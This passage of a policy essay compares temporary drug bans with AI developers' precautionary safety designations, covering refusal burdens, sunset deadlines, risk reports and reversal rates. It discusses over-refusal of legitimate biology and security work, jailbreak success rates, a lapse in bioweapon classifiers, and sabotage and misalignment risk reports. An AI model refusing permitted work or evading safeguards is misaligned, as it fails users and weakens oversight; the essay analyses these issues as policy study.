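On 23 September 2026, DEA proposed placing five more psychedelic tryptamines in Schedule I. Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026) reports that DEA expected the rule to affect few researchers, because HHS had found no active application to test any of the five on people. But the body converts luvesilocin, a drug candidate for postpartum depression, into one of the five. FDA had given luvesilocin a designation for promising treatments in February. DEA's proposal doesn't mention luvesilocin, which leaves it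 unclear whether the listing would cover the drug. Murti (2026), in *SSDP Urges DEA to Protect Psychedelic Research in Federal Register Public Comment*, called for DEA to withdraw the proposal, citing work on luvesilocin and basic neuroscience.

HHS checks for the same kind of application before DEA issues a temporary order. For bromazolam, it found none and therefore told DEA it had no objection. This check can reveal a planned medicine, but it would miss a laboratory testing a drug on zebrafish.

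### Refused requests and interrupted work

The public can usually still use an AI model that has a precautionary designation, but some requests are refused and some tasks are interrupted. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It said they could also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

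How much this disrupts a user depends on how they reach the model. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review a paused action before continuing. When software connects to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more "friction" at launch than it intended in the long run.

Anthropic has measured some of these burdens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version of the kind of classifier that the company later used for ASL-3. The classifier increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a later system, which needed one fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline classifier. The burden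 has therefore fallen quickly, at least for this kind of safeguard.

An average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If, hypothetically, 2 per cent of requests concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, an overall increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean refusing another 19 per cent of biology requests. Some of those refusals would be correct, but biologists would find the model much less useful than the average suggests. Security specialists have a similar problem, because looking for a flaw to fix resembles looking for one to exploit.

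The developer pays for the computation and bears the cost of any delay, such as the pauses in Astra's development, although it may pass some of these costs on through its prices. Users who lose work can switch to another company's model, at least until every leading developer applies similar safeguards. An American scientist who loses access to a drug under a temporary order has no other legal source.

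| Who bears the burden | US temporary order | UK temporary class drug order | Developer's precautionary designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makers and sellers** | Usually up to 20 years in prison for a first offence | Up to 14 years in prison and an unlimited fine | Cost of safeguards, delayed revenue |
| **Ordinary users** | Up to a year in prison for a first possession offence | Search and seizure, but no offence of simple possession | Some refused or interrupted tasks |
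| **Researchers and other specialists** | DEA registration for the substance | Home Office licence | Probably more refusals than other users, and vetting for restricted capabilities |
| **What remains if the classification was wrong** | Time served and lost research | Suppliers' time served and lost research | Lost money and work |

### Vetted access and researcher exemptions

Developers can reduce the burden on specialists by vetting them and giving them access that other users don't have. OpenAI planned to do this for Astra's restricted cybersecurity capabilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Like DEA registration, this gives some people access while keeping the restriction in place for the public.

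The AI designation restricts people less than temporary drug scheduling does. Someone outside Daybreak Blue can still use Astra for most purposes, whereas someone without a DEA registration can't legally possess a Schedule I drug. A developer can also monitor what its vetted users do and cut off access immediately, so it can reasonably admit people on less evidence than an agency that hands over a physical substance.

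Drug researchers, however, have legal rights that a company's customers may lack. Under the bromazolam order, a researcher who qualifies for the 90-day rule can keep working after applying, until DEA formally proposes to refuse the application. If the researcher then asks for a hearing, it must normally take place within 45 days. When OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra, it set out no criteria for admission, deadline for decisions or right of appeal. A defender whom OpenAI turns away has to rely on the company's goodwill or commercial interest.

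Both systems favour insiders. The 90-day rule helps laboratories that already have a Schedule I registration but would not have helped Ramos, and a small group of early testers is likely to include organisations that OpenAI already knows. Vetted access works as a research exemption only if unfamiliar applicants with legitimate work can get it quickly enough for it to be useful.

### Lighter burdens and weaker evidence

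A government or developer can justify a provisional measure on weaker evidence if it imposes little burden, because a lighter burden lowers the probability of danger at which the measure becomes worthwhile. British law follows this reasoning to some extent. A temporary order needs less evidence than full Class A control and omits the Class A possession offence. American law lowers the evidence required but keeps the penalties, so this argument does little to support it. Anthropic's case for ASL-3 depends on the safeguards themselves imposing little burden, since they are the same whether the designation is precautionary or confirmed.

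The objection is that a measure may be cheap because it does little. In the decision rule, *H* is then small as well. Write *H* as *e* × *L*, where *L* is the expected harm from a dangerous model with no restrictions and *e* is the share of it that the measure prevents. The break-even probability becomes

*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Halving a measure's burden halves the probability required to justify it only if the measure remains just as effective. If the lighter measure prevents half as much harm, the required probability does not change. If it prevents only a quarter as much, the required probability doubles, so the lighter measure needs stronger evidence than the heavier one.

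Leaving out a possession offence may pass this test. If the British advisory council's 2019 conclusion about prisons still holds for synthetic opioids, Britain avoids punishing users and loses little protection.

When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the disallowed cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent of the requests still got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is not an estimate of Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of what the model does not refuse. But it shows why a safeguard that leaves a model available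 to the public has to withstand repeated attempts.

A developer that relies on light safeguards to excuse weak evidence of danger therefore needs good evidence that the safeguards work. That should be easier to get than evidence of danger, because the developer can hire people to attack its safeguards before release without settling whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

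## What happens when the time runs out

A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless someone acts to renew it. In drug control, this puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the ban. If an agency loses interest, runs short of staff or can't find the evidence, the ban ends without anyone having to argue against it. Under a permanent ban, by contrast, a drug stays in Schedule I until somebody completes a proceeding to remove it.

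If nothing replaces a temporary order when it lapses, the drug returns to whatever law covered it before. In the United States, that may be only the law on analogues of scheduled drugs. In Britain, the general ban on supplying psychoactive substances, in force since 2016, would still apply, so ministers have less reason than before to fear the deadline.

### How long the drug orders last

Until 2012, a temporary order in the United States lasted one year, and the Attorney General could extend it by six months. That July, Congress doubled these periods to two years and one year. The extension is available only while proceedings for permanent control are under way, so DEA must begin them before the two years are up.

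This condition probably prompted DEA to propose permanent control of the synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-4en-PINACA, but only after the agency had used most of the time available. It published the proposal about ten weeks before the temporary order was due to expire. Under the limits in force before 2012, it would have had to act about a year sooner.

Britain considered the same change in 2016 and rejected it. The Home Office had asked whether temporary class drug orders should last 24 months instead of 12, and the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs saw no strong case for it. The minister responsible agreed in *TCDOs and ACMD position on methylphenidate-based NPS* (Bradley, 2016), because 12 months had been enough for a full assessment in all but one case.

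The exception was a group of seven stimulants related to methylphenidate, the drug sold as Ritalin. Their order was due to expire on 26 June 2016, and the council still wanted more evidence, including data from festivals and drug-related deaths. The government made a new order that took effect the next day. A British minister can therefore keep a drug under temporary control for more than 12 months by making another order, but each new order needs Parliament's approval.

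MPs debated the 2016 order on 20 July. Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2016* (2016) records the minister crediting the first order with reducing injecting-related infections and emergency department admissions in Edinburgh, where people had been repeatedly injecting a product called Burst. The opposition supported renewal but complained that the government had acted too slowly. Ethylphenidate, the most widely used of the seven drugs, had been on the market for five years, and the government had taken four years to issue a temporary order.

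Methiopropamine, another stimulant, became a second exception in November. The council had noticed it replacing the methylphenidate drugs after their ban. Its temporary order expired on 26 November 2016, and the government again made a new one so that the council could gather evidence. Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) (No. 2) Order 2016* (2017) records the debate that followed, in which Labour called the evidence so far "largely anecdotal" but supported the order. The Scottish National Party was disappointed that the ban wasn't permanent.

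Nobody in either debate argued for letting a ban lapse. Ministers cited the fall in harm as a reason to continue, and they would surely have cited a rise as a reason too. A successful ban makes the missing evidence harder to collect, because fewer people take the drug and fewer turn up in hospital. The extra year is most useful, then, for studying what happened before the ban or for laboratory work that doesn't depend on users.

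Still, the British limit worked reasonably well. Both groups of drugs came under permanent control in 2017, within the second year. The council reviewed the power after a request that July and, according to DB Recovery Resources' *ACMD advice*, concluded that it should stay the same.

### Seven years of temporary control

The American order on fentanyl-related substances lasted much longer. On 6 February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed the whole group in Schedule I, using a structural description that covered substances nobody had yet made. The order was due to expire two years later. The ordinary scheduling procedure suited the group poorly because nobody had tested most of its members, and Congress extended the order before it expired.

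| Congress acted in | New end date |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 6 May 2021 |
| May 2021 | 22 October 2021 |
| September 2021 | 28 January 2022 |
| December 2021 | 18 February 2022 |
| February 2022 | 11 March 2022 |
| March 2022 | 31 December 2022 |
| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| July 2025 | None, because control became permanent |

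The HALT Fentanyl Act became law on 16 July 2025, almost seven and a half years after DEA's order. DEA could not have kept a temporary order in force that long on its own. The time limit in the Controlled Substances Act binds the agency, but Congress wrote the limit and can make an exception at any time.

When Congress first extended the class-wide ban, it ordered GAO to study the ban, and GAO reported in April 2021, a few weeks before the new end date. From September 2021, Congress put the extensions into spending bills, so a member who wanted the ban to lapse would have had to vote against funding the government. Four of these extensions lasted less than four months each, too short for anyone to learn much about the drugs.

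The ban would expire unless Congress acted, but few members could risk letting that happen. Fentanyl and related drugs were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and a politician who let the ban lapse could expect blame for later deaths, whether or not the lapse had caused them. Anyone harmed by an unnecessary ban, such as a chemist who abandoned a project, was much less visible.

Even so, the repeated deadlines may have helped critics who objected to the ban's effect on research, because each expiry gave them another chance to bargain. The 2025 act made it easier for scientists to register to work with Schedule I drugs, which DEA's order had not done. The critics might have had less leverage if the ban had been made permanent in 2018.

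Legal scholars disagree about how often sunset clauses lead to a real review. Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), argued that they suit uncertain problems because legislators can decide again once they have seen a law's effects. But Rebecca Kysar, in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), studied expiring tax provisions and argued that they help politicians get around budget rules and extract support from interest groups each time renewal comes up.

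The USA PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001, gives some support to both. Congress set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly renewed the power used to collect phone records, with little change, until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed the scale of the collection. Congress restricted the power in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. The expiry dates gave critics an opportunity that they could use only once they had new information and enough votes. Temporary drug bans rarely attract that kind of opposition.

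### A designation without a date

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it promised further evaluation but set no date for reaching a conclusion. Its first policy, from 2023, had called for evaluations every three months, and Anthropic disclosed a year later that it had finished one round three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter schedule had favoured frequent testing over thorough testing.

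That may well have been right, and three days did no obvious harm. But the British government faced a similar choice after one overrun and kept its limit, which Bradley could have changed only through an act of Parliament. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and a deadline puts less pressure on an organisation that can change it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, the old policy set out the safeguards that future capability levels would require and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide them. The new one dropped the implied pause and the series of levels. Anthropic argued that a developer who paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors.

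ASL-3 remains in use as a description of existing safeguards. Anthropic now plans to maintain those protections, or better ones, with no end date for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore has little practical reason to settle whether Opus 4 needed them in 2025. The precaution has in effect become standard practice without a decision on the original question. The fentanyl order ended in roughly the same way, although Congress did hold a vote.

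For more capable models, Anthropic found that specifying required controls in advance was "overly rigid", so instead of listing controls it now describes what a developer should be able to argue. For known weapons, the argument is that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can adapt such an argument as attacks and defences change, but it is harder for anyone else to say that the developer has failed. Anthropic acknowledges that people may differ greatly over what counts as a good risk assessment. It also presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet them if other developers don't.

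Williams and Freund give another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A fixed date would have forced Anthropic to decide but left that incentive in place, and Anthropic could have decided that the model had not yet crossed the threshold.

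On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required subjective judgements. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

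### Risk reports every three to six months

The new policy does set a recurring deadline, requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. It must review what has changed since the last report and say how much risk remains after safeguards, whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any thresholds, and why the benefits justify continuing.

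If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it has to publish a separate analysis instead of waiting for the next report. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days from then to publish one.

The first two reports appeared in February and August 2026, and the second changed some of the first's conclusions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. The August report also disclosed a serious gap in the safeguards that came with the 2025 designation. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback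 platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The February report came out while the gap was still open, so one round of review missed it, and the report's readers would have had too much confidence in ASL-3. But Anthropic published the correction six months later, so the review process did at least part of its job by making the company revise its own verdict.

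A more basic weakness is that the standard can change between reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes policy changes since February, including new definitions of two thresholds. The latest change to the automated research threshold took effect on 8 July, one week before the report's cutoff date for assessing Anthropic's models. It was meant to clarify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The clarification is sensible, but an agency that reworded its legal test a week before applying it would face awkward questions.

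The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for how much it disclosed but no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. If he is right, the reports are useful evidence about Anthropic's judgement but don't enforce a rule.

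Outside reviewers then disagreed with Anthropic about how close it was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models.

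Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the announcement came in an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus and found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The risk-report cycle thus didn't produce the most important threshold decision of the year, although METR's review may have influenced it. Securities law probably did more than that cycle to determine when the public heard, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while the policy sets no consequence for a late or mistaken Risk Report.

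METR's work also shows that outsiders can only partly check such a decision. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see what the review concluded, but they can't reproduce most of the reasoning.

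Anthropic has also set dates for some of its safety work. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched its outside bug hunters, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on 6 October. The company can revise these goals, but anyone can see whether it meets them. A deadline works better here than for a classification, because building a tool doesn't require the company to reach a conclusion it might prefer to avoid.

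### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google announced a deadline for resolving the precautionary designations described earlier. Google cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in less than four months, but OpenAI's first biology designation was still open after six months.

OpenAI took only 25 days to decide that Astra had reached Critical. One reason is that the tests gave unusually clear results. Another is that the designation had stopped some internal work and the finished model was waiting for release. A developer has a strong motive to resolve a classification that holds up a product. It loses almost nothing by leaving the question open when the safeguards are easy to maintain and the product is already on sale.

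Leading developers do face some outside deadlines. Williams and Freund note that California requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for safety reports. But a developer that has to report a risk can still keep saying that it cannot rule the risk out.

### Which default is safer for a model

If a developer misses the date by which it promised to review a precautionary designation, the safeguards could end, as a temporary drug ban does, or continue until the review is complete.

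In the invented example used earlier, the chance of danger is 30 per cent, the avertable harm is $300 million a year and the safeguards cost $20 million a year. If the review is six months late, continuing the safeguards costs $10 million, while letting them lapse carries an expected harm of 0.3 × $150 million, or $45 million. If the chance of danger is only 5 per cent, the expected harm from a lapse falls to $7.5 million, and letting the safeguards end is slightly cheaper. Continuing them therefore isn't always the better choice, but it can waste no more than they cost, while a lapse could contribute to an irreversible disaster.

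Incentives are a stronger reason to let a temporary drug ban lapse when time runs out but keep an AI developer's safeguards in place. Contract lawyers call a rule a penalty default if it disadvantages the party best placed to avoid it. DEA controls the timing of its own review and generally wants the ban to continue, so the threat of a lapse gives it a reason to finish. A developer also controls the timing, but it pays for the safeguards and may want them gone. If the safeguards ended automatically, the developer could get rid of them by doing nothing.

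Safeguards that continue by default could continue forever, which would mostly harm the biologists and security researchers whose requests the model refuses. The developer may not notice this harm much and, judging by Opus 4, has little reason to reconsider safeguards that place little burden on it. But an unnecessary renewal of a drug ban does far more harm, because it can mean another year of prosecutions, so the case for letting a measure lapse is strongest when the measure punishes people.

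Continuing the existing safeguards also does nothing about the opposite mistake, since a late review might have shown that the model or a successor needed stronger protection. A developer could hold back more capable models until it finishes the review, which would leave users of the current model unaffected and put the company under the kind of commercial pressure that OpenAI had with Astra. But each month of delay would help competitors who had made no such promise, which is the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its implied pause. A developer would therefore be most tempted to change the rule when it began to hold back its models.

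## How often provisional classifications are reversed

Drugs that the United States places under temporary control almost always stay controlled. By November 2025, 110 temporary placements had reached an outcome, and only three had ended with the drug uncontrolled, most recently in 2004. AI developers have publicly settled too few of their precautionary designations to give a meaningful reversal rate.

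### Counting the American and British orders

The DEA doesn't appear to publish a reversal rate for temporary scheduling. But its *Scheduling Actions* (2025), a chronological list of decisions since 1971, marks each temporary placement, so anyone can tally the outcomes.

The result depends slightly on the counting rules. The table below counts each substance once, even if one order covered several, and treats the class of fentanyl-related substances as a single placement. Extensions don't count as new placements. A drug that left the schedule and later came under permanent control counts as permanent. This happened to beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, which was off the schedule for about seven months from May 1987 because DEA missed its deadline, and to MDMA, which was off it for eight weeks in 1988. The table excludes notices that DEA withdrew before issuing an order.

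| Outcome by November 2025 | Temporary placements since 1985 |
|---|---|
| Made permanent by a DEA rule | 96 |
| No permanent DEA rule on the list, but still controlled | 11 |
| Ended with the drug uncontrolled | 3 |
| Still temporary | 22 |
| **Total** | **132** |

None of the eleven without a rule was reversed. Congress itself put seven of them in Schedule I in 2012 and the fentanyl class in 2025. The other three, hallucinogens known as NBOMes, are still in Schedule I, so the list is probably missing an entry.

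The reversal rate is therefore 3 out of 110, or 2.7 per cent. Leaving out the eleven raises it to 3.0 per cent. Five of the 22 pending substances, all synthetic cannabinoids, were permanently scheduled in April and May 2026, which lowers the rate slightly.

This count treats the fentanyl class as one placement, although by September 2025 DEA had issued permanent rules for 31 of its members individually. Counting those 31 separately would lower the reversal rate to about 2 per cent. Congress permanently scheduled the whole class, but it did not have to make the findings the law requires of DEA, so its decision is not evidence that the original judgement was right about every member.

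Britain has used its power much less. Before the orphines, ministers had applied it to five groups of drugs: methoxetamine in 2012, the NBOMes and a group sold as "Benzo Fury" in 2013, and the methylphenidate relatives and methiopropamine in 2015. This count uses groups rather than orders because ministers renewed two of the bans with new orders. All five groups later came under permanent control, so the British reversal rate is zero, but five cases prove little. Even if the true rate were 45 per cent, five independent cases would have a one-in-twenty chance of including no reversals.

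### Three drugs that left the schedule

In November 1985 DEA placed eight drugs related to fentanyl under temporary control because they had appeared on the illicit market, resembled controlled drugs in structure, and would probably have similar effects. DEA often had no biological data on new drugs at that stage, according to its *Correction of Code of Federal Regulations* (2010).

DEA then paid for laboratory studies at the University of Michigan and the Medical College of Virginia to test the compounds for morphine-like activity, pain relief and addictive potential. Most warranted control, but benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl turned out to be "essentially inactive". DEA left these two out when it extended the order, and their control lapsed on 29 November 1986, a year after it began.

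The two compounds had been in street samples alongside active fentanyls, probably as residue from making them. The mistake may have done little harm, because anyone caught with either compound was probably also holding a controlled drug. But it shows that an inactive compound can look hazardous on the three factors DEA considers for temporary orders if it is repeatedly found with a dangerous one.

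DEA also forgot to delete the two compounds from its printed regulations and did not correct the text until June 2010, more than 23 years after the control had ended. Even when a temporary control lapses automatically, someone has to tell the people who follow the rules.

TFMPP, a synthetic drug often sold in combination with the stimulant BZP, came closer to permanent control. DEA placed both drugs under temporary control with a single order in September 2002, proposed permanent control a year later, and extended the order while it finished the process. In March 2004 it made control of BZP permanent and released TFMPP from control.

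Each of the three drugs had been scheduled in an order that covered several substances, and each review separated the drug from others that warranted control. Grouping drugs lets an agency act quickly, but it can also lead the agency to schedule a drug with a weak case for control alongside drugs with stronger ones. The 2023 synthetic cannabinoid order had the same weakness.

DEA placed 26 drugs under temporary control between 1985 and 2003 and later released three of them. It issued no more temporary orders until 2011. Of the placements made from 2011 onward, 84 had reached an outcome by November 2025, and none of those was reversed.

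### Kratom and the notices that DEA withdrew

These figures exclude the best-known withdrawal because DEA never issued the order. In August 2016 it announced that it would temporarily place two compounds from the kratom plant, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), in Schedule I. Kratom users and others objected in large numbers, and DEA withdrew the notice in October. Adding the two compounds as reversals would raise the rate to 5 out of 112, or 4.5 per cent.

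Later evidence mostly supports the decision to withdraw, at least for the plant. The Congressional Research Service, citing the National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that researchers have not found that kratom leaves or mitragynine cause the slow, shallow breathing that makes an opioid overdose deadly, but that they have found this effect with 7-OH. The leaves contain only traces of 7-OH, and the concentrated products that now worry DEA became common years after 2016.

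When DEA returned to 7-OH in July 2026, it did not include mitragynine, and it proposed a limit on 7-OH instead of a complete ban. For processed products such as extracts and pills, the limit was either 0.05 per cent or 1 milligram per item. HHS asked the public for information on the limit at the same time, and in August HHS's *Temporary Placement of 7-Hydroxymitragynine Above a Specified Threshold in Schedule I* (2026) extended the response period. DEA filed the order, with its revised limit, on 4 December.

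Ten years later, DEA has therefore ended up with a much narrower measure than the one it first announced. Mitragynine is still not federally scheduled. If the 2016 order had taken effect, researchers would have needed a Schedule I registration to study either compound, which might have slowed the research that now distinguishes them. But the order might also have made it harder for sellers to build a market for concentrated 7-OH.

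The 7-OH order could still be reversed. The Congressional Research Service thought it too early to tell whether the evidence would be sufficient for permanent control. A bill in Congress, the END 7-OH Act, would permanently add 7-OH to Schedule I while exempting 7-OH that occurs naturally in kratom. If the bill passes, it will remain unknown whether DEA could have justified permanent control on the evidence.

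People who get DEA to withdraw a scheduling notice have usually only delayed its attempt to control the substance. In 2022 DEA also withdrew ordinary proposals to schedule seven psychedelics. It proposed two of them, DOI and DOC, again in 2023 and, according to its record of recent notices, the other five in September 2026. Of these seven substances and the two kratom compounds, mitragynine is the only one that DEA has not tried to control again.

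### How many reversals to expect

If an agency places drugs in Schedule I when it is 60 per cent confident that they belong there, and that confidence is justified, about 40 per cent of the drugs it places will not belong there. An accurate review would reverse all of those placements. For DEA's 110 resolved placements, that would mean about 44 reversals instead of three.

The 60 per cent figure may be only the agency's minimum confidence. If its confidence varied evenly between 60 and 100 per cent, the average would be 80 per cent, and the expected number of reversals among the 110 placements would be about 22, still far more than the actual three.

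Chance can't explain the gap either. None of the 84 placements resolved since 2011 was reversed. Drugs in the same order resemble one another, so these placements are not 84 independent tests of DEA's judgement. But even if each of the 27 orders they came from counts as a single case, the 95 per cent upper bound on the reversal rate is only about 10 per cent.

That leaves the accuracy of the review. Let *d* be the share of classified drugs that belong in Schedule I, and let *f* be the share of mistakes that the review finds. If the review never releases a drug that belongs there, the reversal rate is

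(1 − *d*) × *f*.

Very different combinations of *d* and *f* give the rate in DEA's record.

| Share of drugs that belong in Schedule I | Share of mistakes the review finds | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 6.8% | 2.7% |

In the top row, DEA is almost always right and corrects every mistake. In the bottom row, it is wrong about four drugs in ten and corrects about one mistake in fifteen on review. We can't tell from the reversal rate alone which row is closer to the truth.

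### Why DEA's rate is so low

Good initial judgement is a plausible explanation. People don't usually keep buying a drug that does nothing, so a compound that repeatedly appears in drug seizures and hospital tests probably has some effect. Chemists can also often predict a new drug's effect from its resemblance to a known one. They were right about most of the fentanyl relatives in 1985, when they had less evidence.

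DEA may also choose cases that are easy to confirm. It has limited staff and many new drugs to consider, and it can leave doubtful ones alone. If it does, a low reversal rate is weak evidence of how the agency would perform on harder cases, and no evidence about dangerous drugs it passed over. DEA dropped the kratom notice, a hard case, before it could count as a reversal.

The standard for permanent control also affects how often temporary orders are reversed. Reviewers consider whether the drug meets the criteria for Schedule I, not whether the temporary ban did more good than harm. A new street drug that nobody has tested as a medicine meets the two medical criteria almost automatically. If it also acts like a controlled opioid or cannabinoid, DEA has most of what it needs to control it permanently. Benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl avoided permanent control because they had almost no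 effect.

It is harder to tell whether DEA's reviews would catch a less obvious mistake. The agency looks at new evidence, as it did for MDMB-4en-PINACA. But it made control permanent for the three cannabinoids in the 2023 order for which it had originally described no deaths or hospital cases. Either their resemblance to known drugs was a good guide to their risk, or DEA demanded too little evidence in its review. A stronger check would be for scientists with no stake in the result to retest a random sample of drugs whose control DEA had made permanent.

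Congress, rather than DEA, made the final decision on eight of the 110 placements. It can't easily remove a single doubtful substance from a bill that covers a whole group.

DEA probably reverses few temporary orders because most of the drugs do what it expected, and such drugs rarely fail to meet the standard for permanent scheduling. Given the prison sentences involved, it would be worrying if DEA were wrong 40 per cent of the time. But an agency that is almost never wrong may be waiting too long to act. By the time DEA issued its temporary order for MDMB-4en-PINACA, people had been taking the drug for years. The agency already had a full scientific evaluation of it, so a reversal was unlikely from the start.

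### The AI record

AI developers should expect far more reversals than DEA if they apply their rules as written and later settle each case. A developer that acts because it can't rule out a danger may still think the danger unlikely. In the invented example used earlier, safeguards were justified at any probability above 6.7 per cent. If the models a developer designated had, on average, a 30 per cent probability of having crossed the threshold, about 70 per cent should turn out not to have crossed it. A high reversal rate would then be a normal result of caution, and a very low one would suggest that the developer had waited until it was nearly certain or had stopped investigating.

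The record for AI models is very small. The notable precautionary designations are those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Developers have publicly resolved only two of these five. Google found that Deep Think had not reached the capability level in question, and OpenAI confirmed that Astra had. That is a reversal rate of 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 per cent.

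Deep Think is also an incomplete example of a withdrawal, because Google reversed its provisional judgement about the model's capabilities but kept using safeguards against the same weapons risks with Gemini 3 Pro. By contrast, the legal duties for benzylfentanyl ended when its control lapsed. A developer can keep a precaution it has found unnecessary, perhaps because the next model may need it or because removing it would save little.

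Anthropic's public log of changes to its scaling policy, last updated in May 2026, contains no decision to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 or withdraw any other designation. The log mainly covers the policy itself, so the lack of such an entry is weak evidence that no model's designation was withdrawn.

A lack of reversals would not mean anything until several more cases had been settled. A developer that acted at 60 per cent confidence and reviewed its decisions accurately would still have about an 8 per cent chance of confirming five designations in a row, and a less than 5 per cent chance of confirming six. If it acted at 30 per cent confidence, the chance of confirming even three in a row would be less than 3 per cent. This calculation treats the cases as independent, which understates the chance of a run of confirmations when a company designates successive versions of a model for the same reason.

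### Changing the threshold instead of the classification

A developer can also relax its requirements by changing what a threshold means. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically.

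This change did not reverse any classification, because Anthropic had not placed any model above the old threshold. Under the new rule, a future model that would previously have needed ASL-3 could stay under ASL-2 while the company investigated. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since the ability to write software for several hours is only indirectly connected to a catastrophe, but evidence that a threshold is badly placed does not show that a particular model is safe.

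In the same update, Anthropic disclosed some problems with its earlier tests. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with others it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but a test with that flaw could wrongly clear a model and lead a developer to reverse a designation by mistake.

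Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times since. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. It also promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. In April 2026 it clarified that by a doubling in the pace of AI progress it meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

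The 7-OH limit is a similar case in drug control. DEA changed the limit between July and October 2026, which may have changed whether it covered some products, without anyone deciding that 7-OH had become safer. The limit DEA added for mitragynine pseudoindoxyl may have done the same. A count of drugs removed from the schedule doesn't include these changes, but for a shop selling a product just under the new limit, they have much the same effect as a reversal.

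A count of reversals should therefore list changes to thresholds separately from decisions about models. Treating threshold changes as reversals would exaggerate how often new evidence shows that a model does not need its provisional classification, but omitting them would overlook an important way for a developer to loosen its own requirements.

### Models that nobody tests again

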